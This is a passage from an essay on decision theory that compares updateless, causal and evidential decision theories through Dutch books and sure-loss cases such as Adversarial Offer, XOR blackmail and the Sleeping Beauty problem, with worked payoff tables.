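Here iu(w) is her initial utility for world w, and ic(w : strategy) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The theory is an updateless form of EDT if "on the supposition" means "given that", and an updateless form of CDT if it refers to what the strategy would cause.

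Meacham prefers to define an agent's "initial" credences as those she ought to have if she had no evidence, because choosing the first credences she happened to have would be arbitrary. Several people objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard theory recommends, and that we should judge the theory by its verdicts.

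He concedes that some of the verdicts are strange. For example, suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at the local bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink. Under cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go to the bar, because the value of each strategy is calculated on the supposition that she will follow it.

### Why an updateless agent never picks a dominated policy

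Suppose that policy f does worse than some other available policy g in every state. Then

V(g) − V(f) = sum over all states s of P(s) × (payoff of g in s − payoff of f in s).

Every difference in brackets is positive. The probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one difference has a positive weight, and the sum is above zero. Policy g therefore has a higher value than f, so the agent doesn't pick f.

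Let g be the policy of refusing every bet, which pays nothing in every state. If a series of bets loses money however things turn out, accepting them all is worse than g in every state. So an updateless agent won't accept them all, even if the bookmaker spreads them over several years. The proof still works if she doesn't value every dollar equally, as long as she always prefers more money to less, because g then has higher utility in every state.

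An updateless art dealer can apply this to Lewis's bets. The bookmaker offers her his three bets today as a package, and if the laboratory reports E, he will offer her 60 cents for a $1 bet on A. She has four policies:

| Policy | E true, A true | E true, A false | E false | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy the three bets, don't sell | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | −$0.10 | $0 |
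| Sell after E, buy nothing today | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Buy the three bets and sell after E | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The last row is the Dutch book. The updateless dealer is indifferent between the first two policies, neither of which guarantees a loss. Unlike the original dealer, she uses the prior to decide whether to sell, and selling for 60 cents is a bad policy when judged by the prior.

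### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the probability of each state doesn't depend on the agent's policy, which limits what can count as a state in Newcomb's problem. If "the box is full" and "the box is empty" were states, taking both boxes would be $1,000 better in each, yet an updateless agent who believes that the forecast depends on her policy takes only one. This doesn't violate the theorem, because she believes that the probability of the box being full also depends on her policy. The states have to be something like "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Taking one box then yields $1 million if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice is better in both states.

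An agent who follows the causal version of Meacham's theory divides up the possibilities differently. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, the agent counts the contents of the box as a state and takes both boxes. She too avoids every policy that is dominated, given her own view of what depends on what.

That account also has to be correct. Suppose a swindler poses as Omega. The agent believes he would have given her $10,000 on heads, so her policy is to give him $100 on tails. He also persuades her to bet $50 on tails at even odds, which she considers fair. On heads, she loses the $50 bet and he gives her nothing. On tails, she wins $50 but pays him $100. She loses $50 either way, which she could have avoided by refusing both deals. Strictly, this is fraud rather than a Dutch book, because the swindler knows he will never pay the $10,000 and she doesn't. The opposite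 mistake is to think that Omega's forecasts don't depend on her policy when they do, which can lose her a sure gain in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

She needs a single prior that obeys the probability axioms. If she used one prior on Monday and another on Tuesday, she might buy a bet for 60 cents and sell it back for 50. Occasional changes may do little harm, however. Weinstein (2010) considers someone who abandons his model and forms a new one when it fails a statistical test, in violation of Bayes' rule. In Weinstein's setting, an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when there is no Dutch book against him, and one who almost always follows Bayes' rule is vulnerable only to small ones. (Whether an agent has any prior worth keeping for good is a separate question.)

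Her values have to stay the same too. Meacham describes a second version of cohesive decision theory, which uses the agent's current utilities and her current estimate of what her initial credences were. A follower of this version who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday could pay a dollar on Monday to swap her coffee for tea, and another on Tuesday to swap it back. Under the first version, she would use her initial utilities on both days and make at most one swap.

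She must also be free to refuse the bets, since no policy helps against a thief who takes $5 from her whatever she does. Finally, there must be finitely many bets, because otherwise there may be no best policy to pick.

### Why choosing act by act is not enough

Dai's first version can meet all these conditions and still lead to a dominated policy, because the agent never compares policies. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent, and lets her choose between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ.

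Taking $20 on both sides is best. But suppose she is 90 percent sure that she would take $10 on the other side, and believes that her present choice has no bearing on that one. She values $10 at 0.9 × 10 = $9 and $20 at 0.1 × 20 = $2, so she takes $10, and she would do the same on the other side. Her prediction was correct, but she gets $10 in both states when she could have had $20. Any confidence above two thirds has the same effect.

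With different payments, she suffers a sure loss. Suppose she has to answer yes or no. Saying yes on both sides of the coin costs her $1, saying no on both costs nothing, and a mismatch costs $10. If she is 90 percent sure that she would say yes on the other side, saying yes has an expected cost of $1.90 and saying no one of $9. She therefore says yes on both sides and loses $1 however the coin lands. Unlike in Lewis's book, a single refusal can be costly. She pays nothing only if she refuses on both sides, and in the first version she never considers the two refusals together.

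She is stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only her own. cousin_it points out that when all the players want the same thing, the policy that is best for everyone is an equilibrium. In LessWrong's example, taking $10 on both sides is also an equilibrium, but a worse one. Comparing whole policies lets an agent leave a bad equilibrium, which she can't do by considering changes to one act at a time.

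In ordinary betting, the first version is as safe as the second, because each act affects only the payoff after its own observation.

### What an updateless agent will pay for a bet

Suppose that a bookmaker will offer the agent a $1 bet on A at price q if she observes E, and that nothing else depends on whether she buys it. If she adopts the policy of buying, she gains 1 − q when E and A are both true, loses q when E is true and A is false, and gets nothing when E is false. By the prior, the policy is worth

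P(A and E) × (1 − q) − P(E and not A) × q = P(A and E) − q × P(E).

Refusing is worth nothing, so she will buy as long as this isn't negative. If P(E) is above zero, the highest price she will accept is therefore

q = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A | E).

The value of selling the bet is the same expression with its sign reversed, so P(A | E) is also the lowest price at which she will sell. For the art dealer this is 80 cents, so she will turn down the bookmaker's offer of 60 cents, just as she would if she had conditionalized on the laboratory's report.

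The same holds for any ordinary bet on any claim after any observation with a positive prior probability. Since a credence here is a betting price, a bookmaker who saw only her ordinary bets couldn't tell her from a conditionalizer. Lewis's Dutch book fails against her because her price for the bet on A after E matches her price for the refundable bet today.

Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule. An updateless agent instead starts with the best policy and keeps to it without updating. In ordinary cases, this policy leads her to the same prices that Bayes' rule would give.

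### Losing on one side to gain on the other

The two kinds of agent choose differently when buying the bet after a report of E affects what happens if E is false. Suppose the art dealer has a rich and perceptive patron. If the laboratory reports that E is false, he will give her 30 cents, but only if he forecast that she would have paid $1.05 for a $1 bet on A after a report of E.

| Policy | E true, A true | E true, A false | E false | Value by the prior |
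|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1.05 after E | −$0.05 | −$1.05 | +$0.30 | +$0.025 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless dealer who trusts his forecast will pay. After the report of E, she hands over $1.05 for a ticket that can't return more than $1, and she knows it. A conditionalizer would not go above 80 cents. In general, a gift of g when E is false raises the highest price the updateless agent will accept from P(A | E) to

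P(A | E) + g × P(not E) / P(E),

which in this case is $1.10. That figure is no longer a credence, since part of the money pays for a chance at the gift.

By the time she buys the ticket, she is certain to lose at least 5 cents. This isn't a Dutch book, because E might have been false, in which case she would have gained 30 cents. A bookmaker can't turn it into one by keeping the 5 cents and cancelling the gift, because she won't pay more than 80 cents if she knows there is no gift. Paying the stranger after tails has the same structure.

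Threats work in a similar way. In an example from LessWrong, with figures added here, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. A theft costs her $30, and carrying out the threat costs her another $50. Bob always steals from people who would let it go, and one time in ten from people who wouldn't. If Alice's policy is to let it go, she loses $30 every time, whereas if her policy is to retaliate, she loses $80 one time in ten, or $8 on average.

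Standard game theory requires every threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes, so it excludes this policy, but an updateless Alice adopts it. The policy leaves her $50 worse off than doing nothing when Bob steals anyway and $30 better off when the threat deters him, so neither policy dominates the other.

All these calculations include outcomes that the agent's evidence has since ruled out. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* objects that the policy is best only by the prior, and that the agent no longer has the prior's uncertainty when she must act. In every state still possible after the report of E, the dealer does better by keeping her $1.05. Someone might well criticize her for paying it, but a bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit from her willingness to pay, because his plan must also cover a report that E is false.

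## Sure losses for causal and evidential decision theory

The art dealer loses money because she plans to update badly. But an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms, and who conditionalizes on everything she learns, can still be sure to lose money to a bookmaker because of how she evaluates her own acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct such a case for followers of CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

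The argument starts with a problem called Adversarial Offer. Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. Both think his prediction is right with probability 0.75. She has no coin or other random device whose outcome he can't predict.

An EDT buyer reasons that whichever box she buys will probably be empty. It contains $3 with probability 0.25, so buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and she buys nothing.

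A CDT buyer reasons that the money is already in place, and asks how likely each box is to be full before she takes her own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her credences that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full unless he forecast box 1, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more. By her reckoning, that box is worth at least ½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50 after she has paid for it, and she buys.

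Suppose she is 60 percent confident that the seller forecast box 1 and 40 percent confident that he forecast box 2. Box 2 then looks worth 80 cents more than it costs. Once she buys it, though, her purchase is evidence that he forecast box 2, so she values the box at 75 cents after paying a dollar for it. She could foresee this regret, but if she switched to box 1, she would regret that choice instead.

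An updateless agent who thinks the forecast depends on her policy buys nothing, because a policy of buying either box has an expected value of −$0.25. A causal updateless agent, whose prior was formed after the forecast, treats the contents as fixed and buys a box. Comparing policies instead of acts doesn't help her, because she has only one decision to make, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

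### Paying to be kept from the boxes

So far the buyer loses only on average, and one time in four she gains $2. To make the loss certain, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an offer before the sale. Selling her a box and then charging a small fee to undo the purchase wouldn't work, because a buyer who foresaw the fee wouldn't buy in the first place. The seller makes his forecast on Sunday and will bring the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to stay away if she pays him 20 cents. She knows all the rules but can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

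On Monday, a causal decision theorist treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event outside her present control. She knows that she will buy a box and that it has a three in four chance of being empty. She therefore expects to lose 25 cents on average if she faces the boxes, so she pays the 20 cents to avoid them.

| Policy | He forecast box 1 | He forecast box 2 | He forecast no purchase |
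|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Monday | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Don't pay, buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Don't pay, buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Don't pay, buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is a dominated policy, since she could have refused both offers and kept her 20 cents. Rhoda's binding fee still left her with $99.50, whereas this buyer ends up with less than she started with. The problem is what she will do on Tuesday, since she would also pay if she followed EDT on Monday but knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday.

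A bookmaker isn't supposed to know more than the agent, but this seller knows what is in the boxes because he filled them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could make the forecast, fill the boxes by the same rule and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. The seller then knows as much about their contents as the buyer does, and he can still collect 20 cents on Monday if he knows that she follows CDT.

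An updateless agent who thinks the forecast depends on her policy refuses to pay on Monday and buys nothing on Tuesday. An updateless agent who evaluates policies causally also refuses to pay, because buying nothing is better than paying whatever the forecast. But she ranks buying a box on Tuesday highest, and that policy loses 25 cents on average. She avoids the sure loss but on average loses 5 cents more than the agent who takes it.

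### Whether a buyer can be unpredictable

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies. A supporter of CDT could deny that anyone can set up such an offer, call the offer irrelevant to a theory of rational choice, accept CDT's advice about it, modify CDT to avoid the loss, or give up CDT's central principle and stop recommending both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The first reply works only if the buyer is almost completely unpredictable. If the seller predicts her choice of box correctly with probability ½ + ε, he can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box and make money on average. With an accuracy of only 55 percent, he could use $2.10. A buyer who follows CDT values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, so she pays a dollar for a box that contains 94.5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure.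 Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

Not all supporters of CDT think such forecasts are far-fetched. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could set up a real Newcomb problem today, using statistical patterns to predict people well enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. He thinks taking both boxes is right. But he argues that adding a later bet on whether the forecast was right, as in the problem Schwarz used to test plans, would require fantastic technology, such as a machine that simulates the participant's thoughts. Someone who accepts Neal's realistic cases can't reject Adversarial Offer merely because it contains a forecaster.

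If the seller can't foresee how a coin will land, the buyer gains at least 50 cents on average by letting it choose her box. However, CDT doesn't recommend tossing it. By her own estimate, a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better one. She will consider tossing only if the boxes tie, and never if she breaks ties alphabetically. She won't pay for a coin either. *Dicing with death* discusses a case by Arif Ahmed in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for you there. For a small fee, you can let a coin that Death can't predict decide where you go. This would cut your chance of dying from nearly 1 to about one half, yet CDT seems to advise against it, because if you are undecided, you already think each city gives you an even chance of survival.

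The seller can also punish the buyer for tossing a coin by emptying both boxes if he sees her take one out. Tossing then causes her to buy an empty box, so CDT tells her not to toss, and she is back in the original problem. A supporter of CDT might object that the seller couldn't reliably tell whether she was randomizing, especially if she did it in her head. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why this should be harder than predicting a deliberate choice.

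If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict it perfectly. The first reply then implies that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. The second reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases. They answer that even if this were so, people would still want a theory that gave good advice to predictable agents, including AI systems. Adversarial Offer also closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

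### Accepting the loss or changing the theory

The third reply is to accept that the buyer pays on Monday. Supporters of CDT already accept something similar in Newcomb's problem. There, CDT recommends paying to commit yourself to one box before the predictor examines you, but taking both boxes afterwards, because nothing you do after the examination can affect the forecast. EDT's advice changes in the same way in Drescher's problem once the agent has seen into both boxes. But the seller made his forecast on Sunday, so between Monday and Tuesday the buyer neither loses influence over it nor learns anything about it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes her inconsistency harder to excuse.

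CDT can be modified to let the buyer choose only an equilibrium, as in Schwarz's versions, but none of her three options is one. If she is going to buy one box, the other looks better. If she is going to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying looks better. An unpredictable coin toss would be an equilibrium, but not if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he predicts a toss.

Another response is to have the agent follow the policy on Tuesday that she would have committed herself to earlier, but it is hard to say how much earlier. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she goes back to just before her first decision, she starts before the scan and takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, she starts after the scan and takes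 both. Under Meacham's rule, she makes the same choice either way, because the rule always goes back to her initial credences.

Oesterheld and Conitzer view most favourably a modification that gives the buyer several priors, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If she judges each option by the prior least favourable to it, both boxes look like bad purchases, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better on every prior. However, an agent who chooses this way can depart from her own plans, as the example of the forecaster and her neighbour's light showed.

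### Staying undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack a crude form of CDT, in which the buyer uses the credences she had before she began to deliberate. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce similarly objects that Andy Egan, in one of his examples, makes the agent commit before she has used all her information about what her acts will cause.

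That information includes the way she is leaning. *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (Arntzenius 2007) describes an agent who adjusts her credence about what she will do a little at a time, until her rules no longer require a change. Suppose the buyer is 60 percent confident that she will buy box 1 and 40 percent confident that she will buy box 2. Assume also that when the seller is wrong, he has forecast the other box. She then thinks box 2 is full with probability 0.55 and box 1 with probability 0.45. Box 2 looks better, so she shifts towards it until she is evenly balanced, when each box looks worth 50 cents more than it costs.

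Being evenly balanced isn't enough to make her money, because something still has to tip her towards one box. Schwarz thinks the outcome depends on whether the seller can foresee what that will be. If he can't, she should stay undecided, refuse to pay on Monday and expect a profit on Tuesday. She then does better than the EDT buyer, who makes nothing. If he can foresee it, the box she ends up with is still empty three times in four, and even indecision is unstable, because it is worth −25 cents while each box looks worth +50. The idea that she should buy a box at that point doesn't appeal to Schwarz. He thinks it is better to buy nothing, or perhaps that no option is rational or irrational. If she knows that she will foolishly buy one anyway, paying the 20 cents seems reasonable to him.

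An agent who follows Schwarz's version of CDT therefore profits from a seller who can't foresee how the agent will be tipped. If the seller can foresee this, the theory no longer recommends the sure loss, but it may not recommend an alternative.

Schwarz finds another case, from Gallow, more troubling because the buyer has a clear best act at the second step. She first takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the third. If she expects to keep her box, it is empty and the next one contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. If she expects to swap, her current box contains the bill and the next one is empty, so swapping would again leave her $40 better off. Under CDT, she should therefore swap in either case. If the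 predictor never errs, she loses $60 for certain, while an EDT agent keeps her box and breaks even. Both kinds of updateless agent also keep their box, because "take A and swap it for B" costs $60 more than "take B and keep it", whatever the boxes contain.

Gallow defends CDT by comparing the agent at different times to separate people who each choose sensibly but together do badly. Schwarz thinks this can't be right when they all want the same thing, the largest total payoff. He instead compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor gives followers of CDT worse options. An agent who will swap boxes finds a bill for $100 in her first box, while one who will keep her first box finds nothing in it. Both Gallow and Schwarz accept that the agent loses money, but deny that this shows a mistake in any of her choices.

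### Betting against one's own expectations

In the cases so far, someone designs the boxes to exploit CDT. Abram Demski has argued that a bookmaker can profit by adding bets to any decision where an agent's causal expectations differ from her conditional ones.

The first version, Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses a case like Ahmed's, but without the coin. Death has predicted whether an agent will stay in Damascus or flee. A CDT agent who is evenly undecided thinks she has an even chance of surviving either way. When she chooses, she can also make a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if she survives. Her causal expectations give the bet an expected profit of half a unit, so she takes it. Once she has acted, she is sure that Death has found her, so she accepts half a unit for promising to pay 3 if she survives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and she loses half a unit overall. She can't protect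 herself by declining the first bet, because the bookmaker makes the second offer regardless.

One commenter objected that a bet can change which act is best. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray disrupted her brain. Turning right is then a sign of disaster, although it wouldn't cause one. If a bookmaker offers her a large enough reward for turning right, she will do so deliberately, and turning right will no longer be a sign of disaster. Demski replied that the bets should be kept too small to affect her choice.

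The revised argument of 2020 gives a general recipe. Take an act with a causal expected payoff c and a lower conditional expected payoff e. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells her a contract that applies only if she performs the act, and then pays her c minus whatever she actually receives. (If the difference is negative, she pays him.) At this stage she is only predicting her own act, so the contract is worth

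P(act) × (c − e).

When she decides, she evaluates the act by what it would cause. She then expects to receive exactly c from the act, so the contract looks worthless to her. If she does anything else, the contract doesn't apply. She is therefore willing to sell it back for a tiny amount whatever she decides to do.

Suppose that the buyer in Adversarial Offer is equally likely to buy either box, and let the act be buying box 1. Then c is $0.50 and e is −$0.25, so beforehand the contract is worth ½ × 0.75, or about 37 cents. The bookmaker sells it to her for 20 cents and buys it back for 10 as she makes her choice. Whatever she chooses, she ends up 10 cents worse off than if she had made the same choice without the contract.

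A buyer with foresight would decline the contract, as Maher's dealer declined her first bets. The bookmaker can respond as Skyrms did and later offer her 10 cents for the same contract even if she hasn't bought one. She will accept the 10 cents and owe him a contract that she values today at 37 cents, so buying it today costs her less. An updateless agent never makes both trades, because the same act without them leaves her 10 cents better off in every state.

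The bookmaker's profit shrinks with the probability of the act. If she has a one in a thousand chance of buying box 1, the contract is worth less than a tenth of a cent, and if she is certain that she won't buy it, the contract is worth nothing. A causal decision theorist who knows that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe from the bookmaker. CDT and EDT agree on what she will get by taking both and differ only over taking one, to which she assigns zero probability. Demski replies that real agents are rarely so sure of what they will do, and that CDT is meant to advise people who might not follow it. Demski concludes that causal and conditional expectations should agree for any act the agent might really perform, which does not amount to an argument for EDT.

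### A bettor who knows whether she will win

EDT avoids losing money on the boxes, but it does badly in other cases. In an example from Arntzenius, Mary must bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox before each game between them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Mary knows the Yankees win 90 percent of the time. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

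If Mary follows EDT and hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is better, because it pays $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet is again better, because it costs her $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses 70 cents a game on average. Betting on the Yankees every time would have gained her 70 cents a game. (This isn't a Dutch book, because she wins $2 whenever the Red Sox do.)

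Before the announcement, EDT also favours the Yankees, because betting on them is a sign that Mary is about to hear good news. Once she has heard the news, her bet gives her no further evidence about it. Arntzenius counts this foreseeable change of preference against EDT. It should be worth listening to someone who has more information than you but otherwise shares your beliefs and desires, yet Mary would do better to ignore her later self's advice.

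A CDT agent bets on the Yankees, since her bet can't affect the game. But Arntzenius assumes that she has no opinion about which bet she will make. If she knew she would bet on the Yankees and heard that she would lose, she would conclude that the Red Sox would win, and would want to bet on them instead. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such cases raise no new problems for CDT, though some of them revive old ones.

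Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that undermines its force against EDT. The story is certainly strained, because the predictor can't be right about every game if Mary responds to him in certain ways. Suppose she bets on the Yankees if she hears that she will win and on the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. When the Red Sox are going to win, the predictor can't tell her the truth. If he announces a win, she backs the Yankees and loses, and if he announces a loss, she backs the Red Sox and wins. Her actual policy of always backing the Red Sox doesn't cause this problem.

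In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz discusses another answer from Ahmed, that we should judge Mary by what she could foresee from her evidence when she bet. Once she has heard that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Schwarz replies that this judges EDT by its own standard. He admits that his preferred comparison, which holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, favours CDT in the same way. He concludes that all arguments from who ends up richer beg the question. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a sure loss partly for this reason, since CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate an expected loss.

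An updateless Mary bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her. Under her prior, that policy has an expected value of 70 cents a game, compared with −70 cents for always betting on the Red Sox.

### Blackmail about termites

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a case called XOR blackmail against EDT. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites. An honest and reliable predictor, who knows whether it does, writes to ask you for $1,000. The letter explains that he has sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either you have termites, or you will pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".)

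Suppose that termites would do $1 million of damage. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has them. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already described a blackmail case in which CDT refuses for the same reason, with a scandal in place of the termites.

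An updateless agent also refuses to pay. If her prior for termites is one in ten, it is one in ten whether her policy is to pay or refuse, because her policy affects only when the letter comes and whether she pays.

| Policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, pays nothing | letter comes, pays $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter comes, pays nothing | no letter, pays nothing |

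A policy of paying has an expected cost of $900 and doesn't make termites any less likely. It isn't dominated, because the two policies do equally well if the house has termites.

Lewis accused EDT in 1981 of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right but chose the wrong example, because cohesive and functional decision theory agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem. The termite letter is a better example, since theories that compare whole policies recommend refusing to pay. An EDT agent could answer, as Ahmed does for Mary, that among people who have received the letter, those who pay all have sound houses and those who refuse all have termites. But this is because the predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound, and to refusers only when their houses have termites.

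One more bet turns the EDT agent's average loss into a sure loss. Before any letter can arrive, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $900, a fair price by her prior, that pays $1,000 if she has no termites. If she has termites, the ticket pays nothing and no letter comes, so she loses $900. If she has none, she gains $100 on the ticket but pays $1,000 when the letter arrives, so she again loses $900. Even if she foresees this, she will prefer to buy the ticket once the bookmaker takes a few dollars off the price, because without it she already expects to lose $900 on average.

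The letter-writer has to know about the termites, but the bookmaker doesn't if the writer is a third party who passes the $1,000 on to him. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same device to keep their seller ignorant of what is in the boxes, so someone who accepts it against CDT can't easily reject it here. An updateless agent may also buy the ticket, but she won't pay the $1,000, so she finishes $100 ahead if her house is sound. Conitzer has also devised a Dutch book against EDT that relies on the agent losing her memory instead of on a forecaster.

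## Sure losses when memory is erased

If a follower of CDT or EDT forgets the bets she has made, a bookmaker can win money from her even without a forecaster. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be at that point.

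Halfers say that when Sleeping Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be one half. They argue that it was one half on Sunday and she was sure to wake whichever way the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say it should be one third, because over many runs of the experiment only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Conditionalization doesn't obviously settle the matter, because Beauty has not only woken up but also lost track of the day. (Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a standard Bayesian model can still represent the problem, and that the thirder's answer then satisfies the usual principles.) Philosophers have therefore tried to settle it with bets.

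### A bet at every waking

Christopher Hitchcock published a diachronic Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015) describes the bets in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 bet that pays $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a $10 bet that pays $20 on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
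| Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's waking bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's waking bet | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

At a credence of one half, the agent considers every bet fair. If the bookmaker adds a dollar to each, the agent prefers accepting each bet to declining it, but she still loses $3 on heads and $2 on tails.

The bookmaker needs no inside knowledge, because he could take the same drug, wake on the same days, and still know to offer the bet whenever he found Beauty awake. Hitchcock contrasts this with an unfair book against thirders. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on heads, and on Monday she pays $20 for one that returns $30 on tails. She loses $5 either way, but only if the bookmaker doesn't repeat the second offer on Tuesday, so he or someone helping him has to know what day it is. If Beauty knew his plan, she could infer from the second offer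 that it was Monday, and she would refuse.

A halfer who follows CDT buys the waking bet because she ignores her choice at any other waking. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that after tails she will have the same information at both wakings, and so will make the same choice. She values accepting at half of $10 minus half of $20, or −$5, so she declines. Draper and Pust raised this problem for Hitchcock's argument in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty* (2008), using a calculation that Arntzenius had published in 2002.

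The most that Beauty will pay at each waking for a $1 bet on heads therefore depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads 1/2 | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Credence in heads 1/3 | 33 cents | 20 cents |

On Sunday, she would want her later price to be 33 cents. A policy of paying q at every waking gains 1 − q on heads and loses 2q on tails, so it breaks even when q is one third. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concludes that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. According to Conitzer, Briggs later proved that both combinations are immune to Dutch books, although the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Each combination counts the extra waking exactly once, the thirder in her credence and the EDT agent in her payoffs.

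An EDT thirder counts the extra waking twice, and a bookmaker can exploit that too. On Sunday she bets $19 on heads at even odds. At each waking the bookmaker pays her $8 for her promise to pay back $30 if the coin landed heads. She values this deal at $3.33, because she assigns probability one third to losing $22 and two thirds to gaining $16. She loses $3 overall whether the coin lands heads ($19 − $22) or tails ($16 − $19).

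In a more extravagant example from the forum debates, an agent cares only about how much money a charity receives. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $100 for the charity. Suppose she plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, make a thousand copies of herself in her present state of mind. By a thirder's reasoning, she is then about 91 percent likely to be in the world where the ticket wins, because most people in her state of mind are there. She therefore values the plan at about $91, although the ticket is worth $1 beforehand.

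The thirder's odds also suit a CDT agent who wants her wealth to grow over many repetitions. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, shows this using the Kelly criterion, which stakes the fraction of wealth that maximizes its expected growth rate. If Beauty can bet on tails at even odds at each waking, a thirder stakes a third of her wealth each time. Heads multiplies her wealth by 2/3, and tails multiplies it by 4/3 twice, so over many experiments it grows by an average of about 9 percent per experiment. A halfer who sizes her stake by her credence bets nothing.

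### Whether the causal halfer has made a mistake

Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, isn't troubled by the loss and compares Beauty to someone playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. In the version he discusses, she pays $65 on Sunday for a bet that returns $140 on tails, and $40 at each waking for a bet that returns $100 on heads. If she takes every bet, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands.

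Suppose she accepts at any other waking but refuses now. She then loses $65 on heads and gains $35 on tails, an average loss of $15, so accepting is better. Accepting is also better if she refuses at any other waking. She would do best to refuse at every waking, but she controls only what she does at this one. Schwarz concludes that she rationally accepts a loss, just as someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem rationally accepts getting less money.

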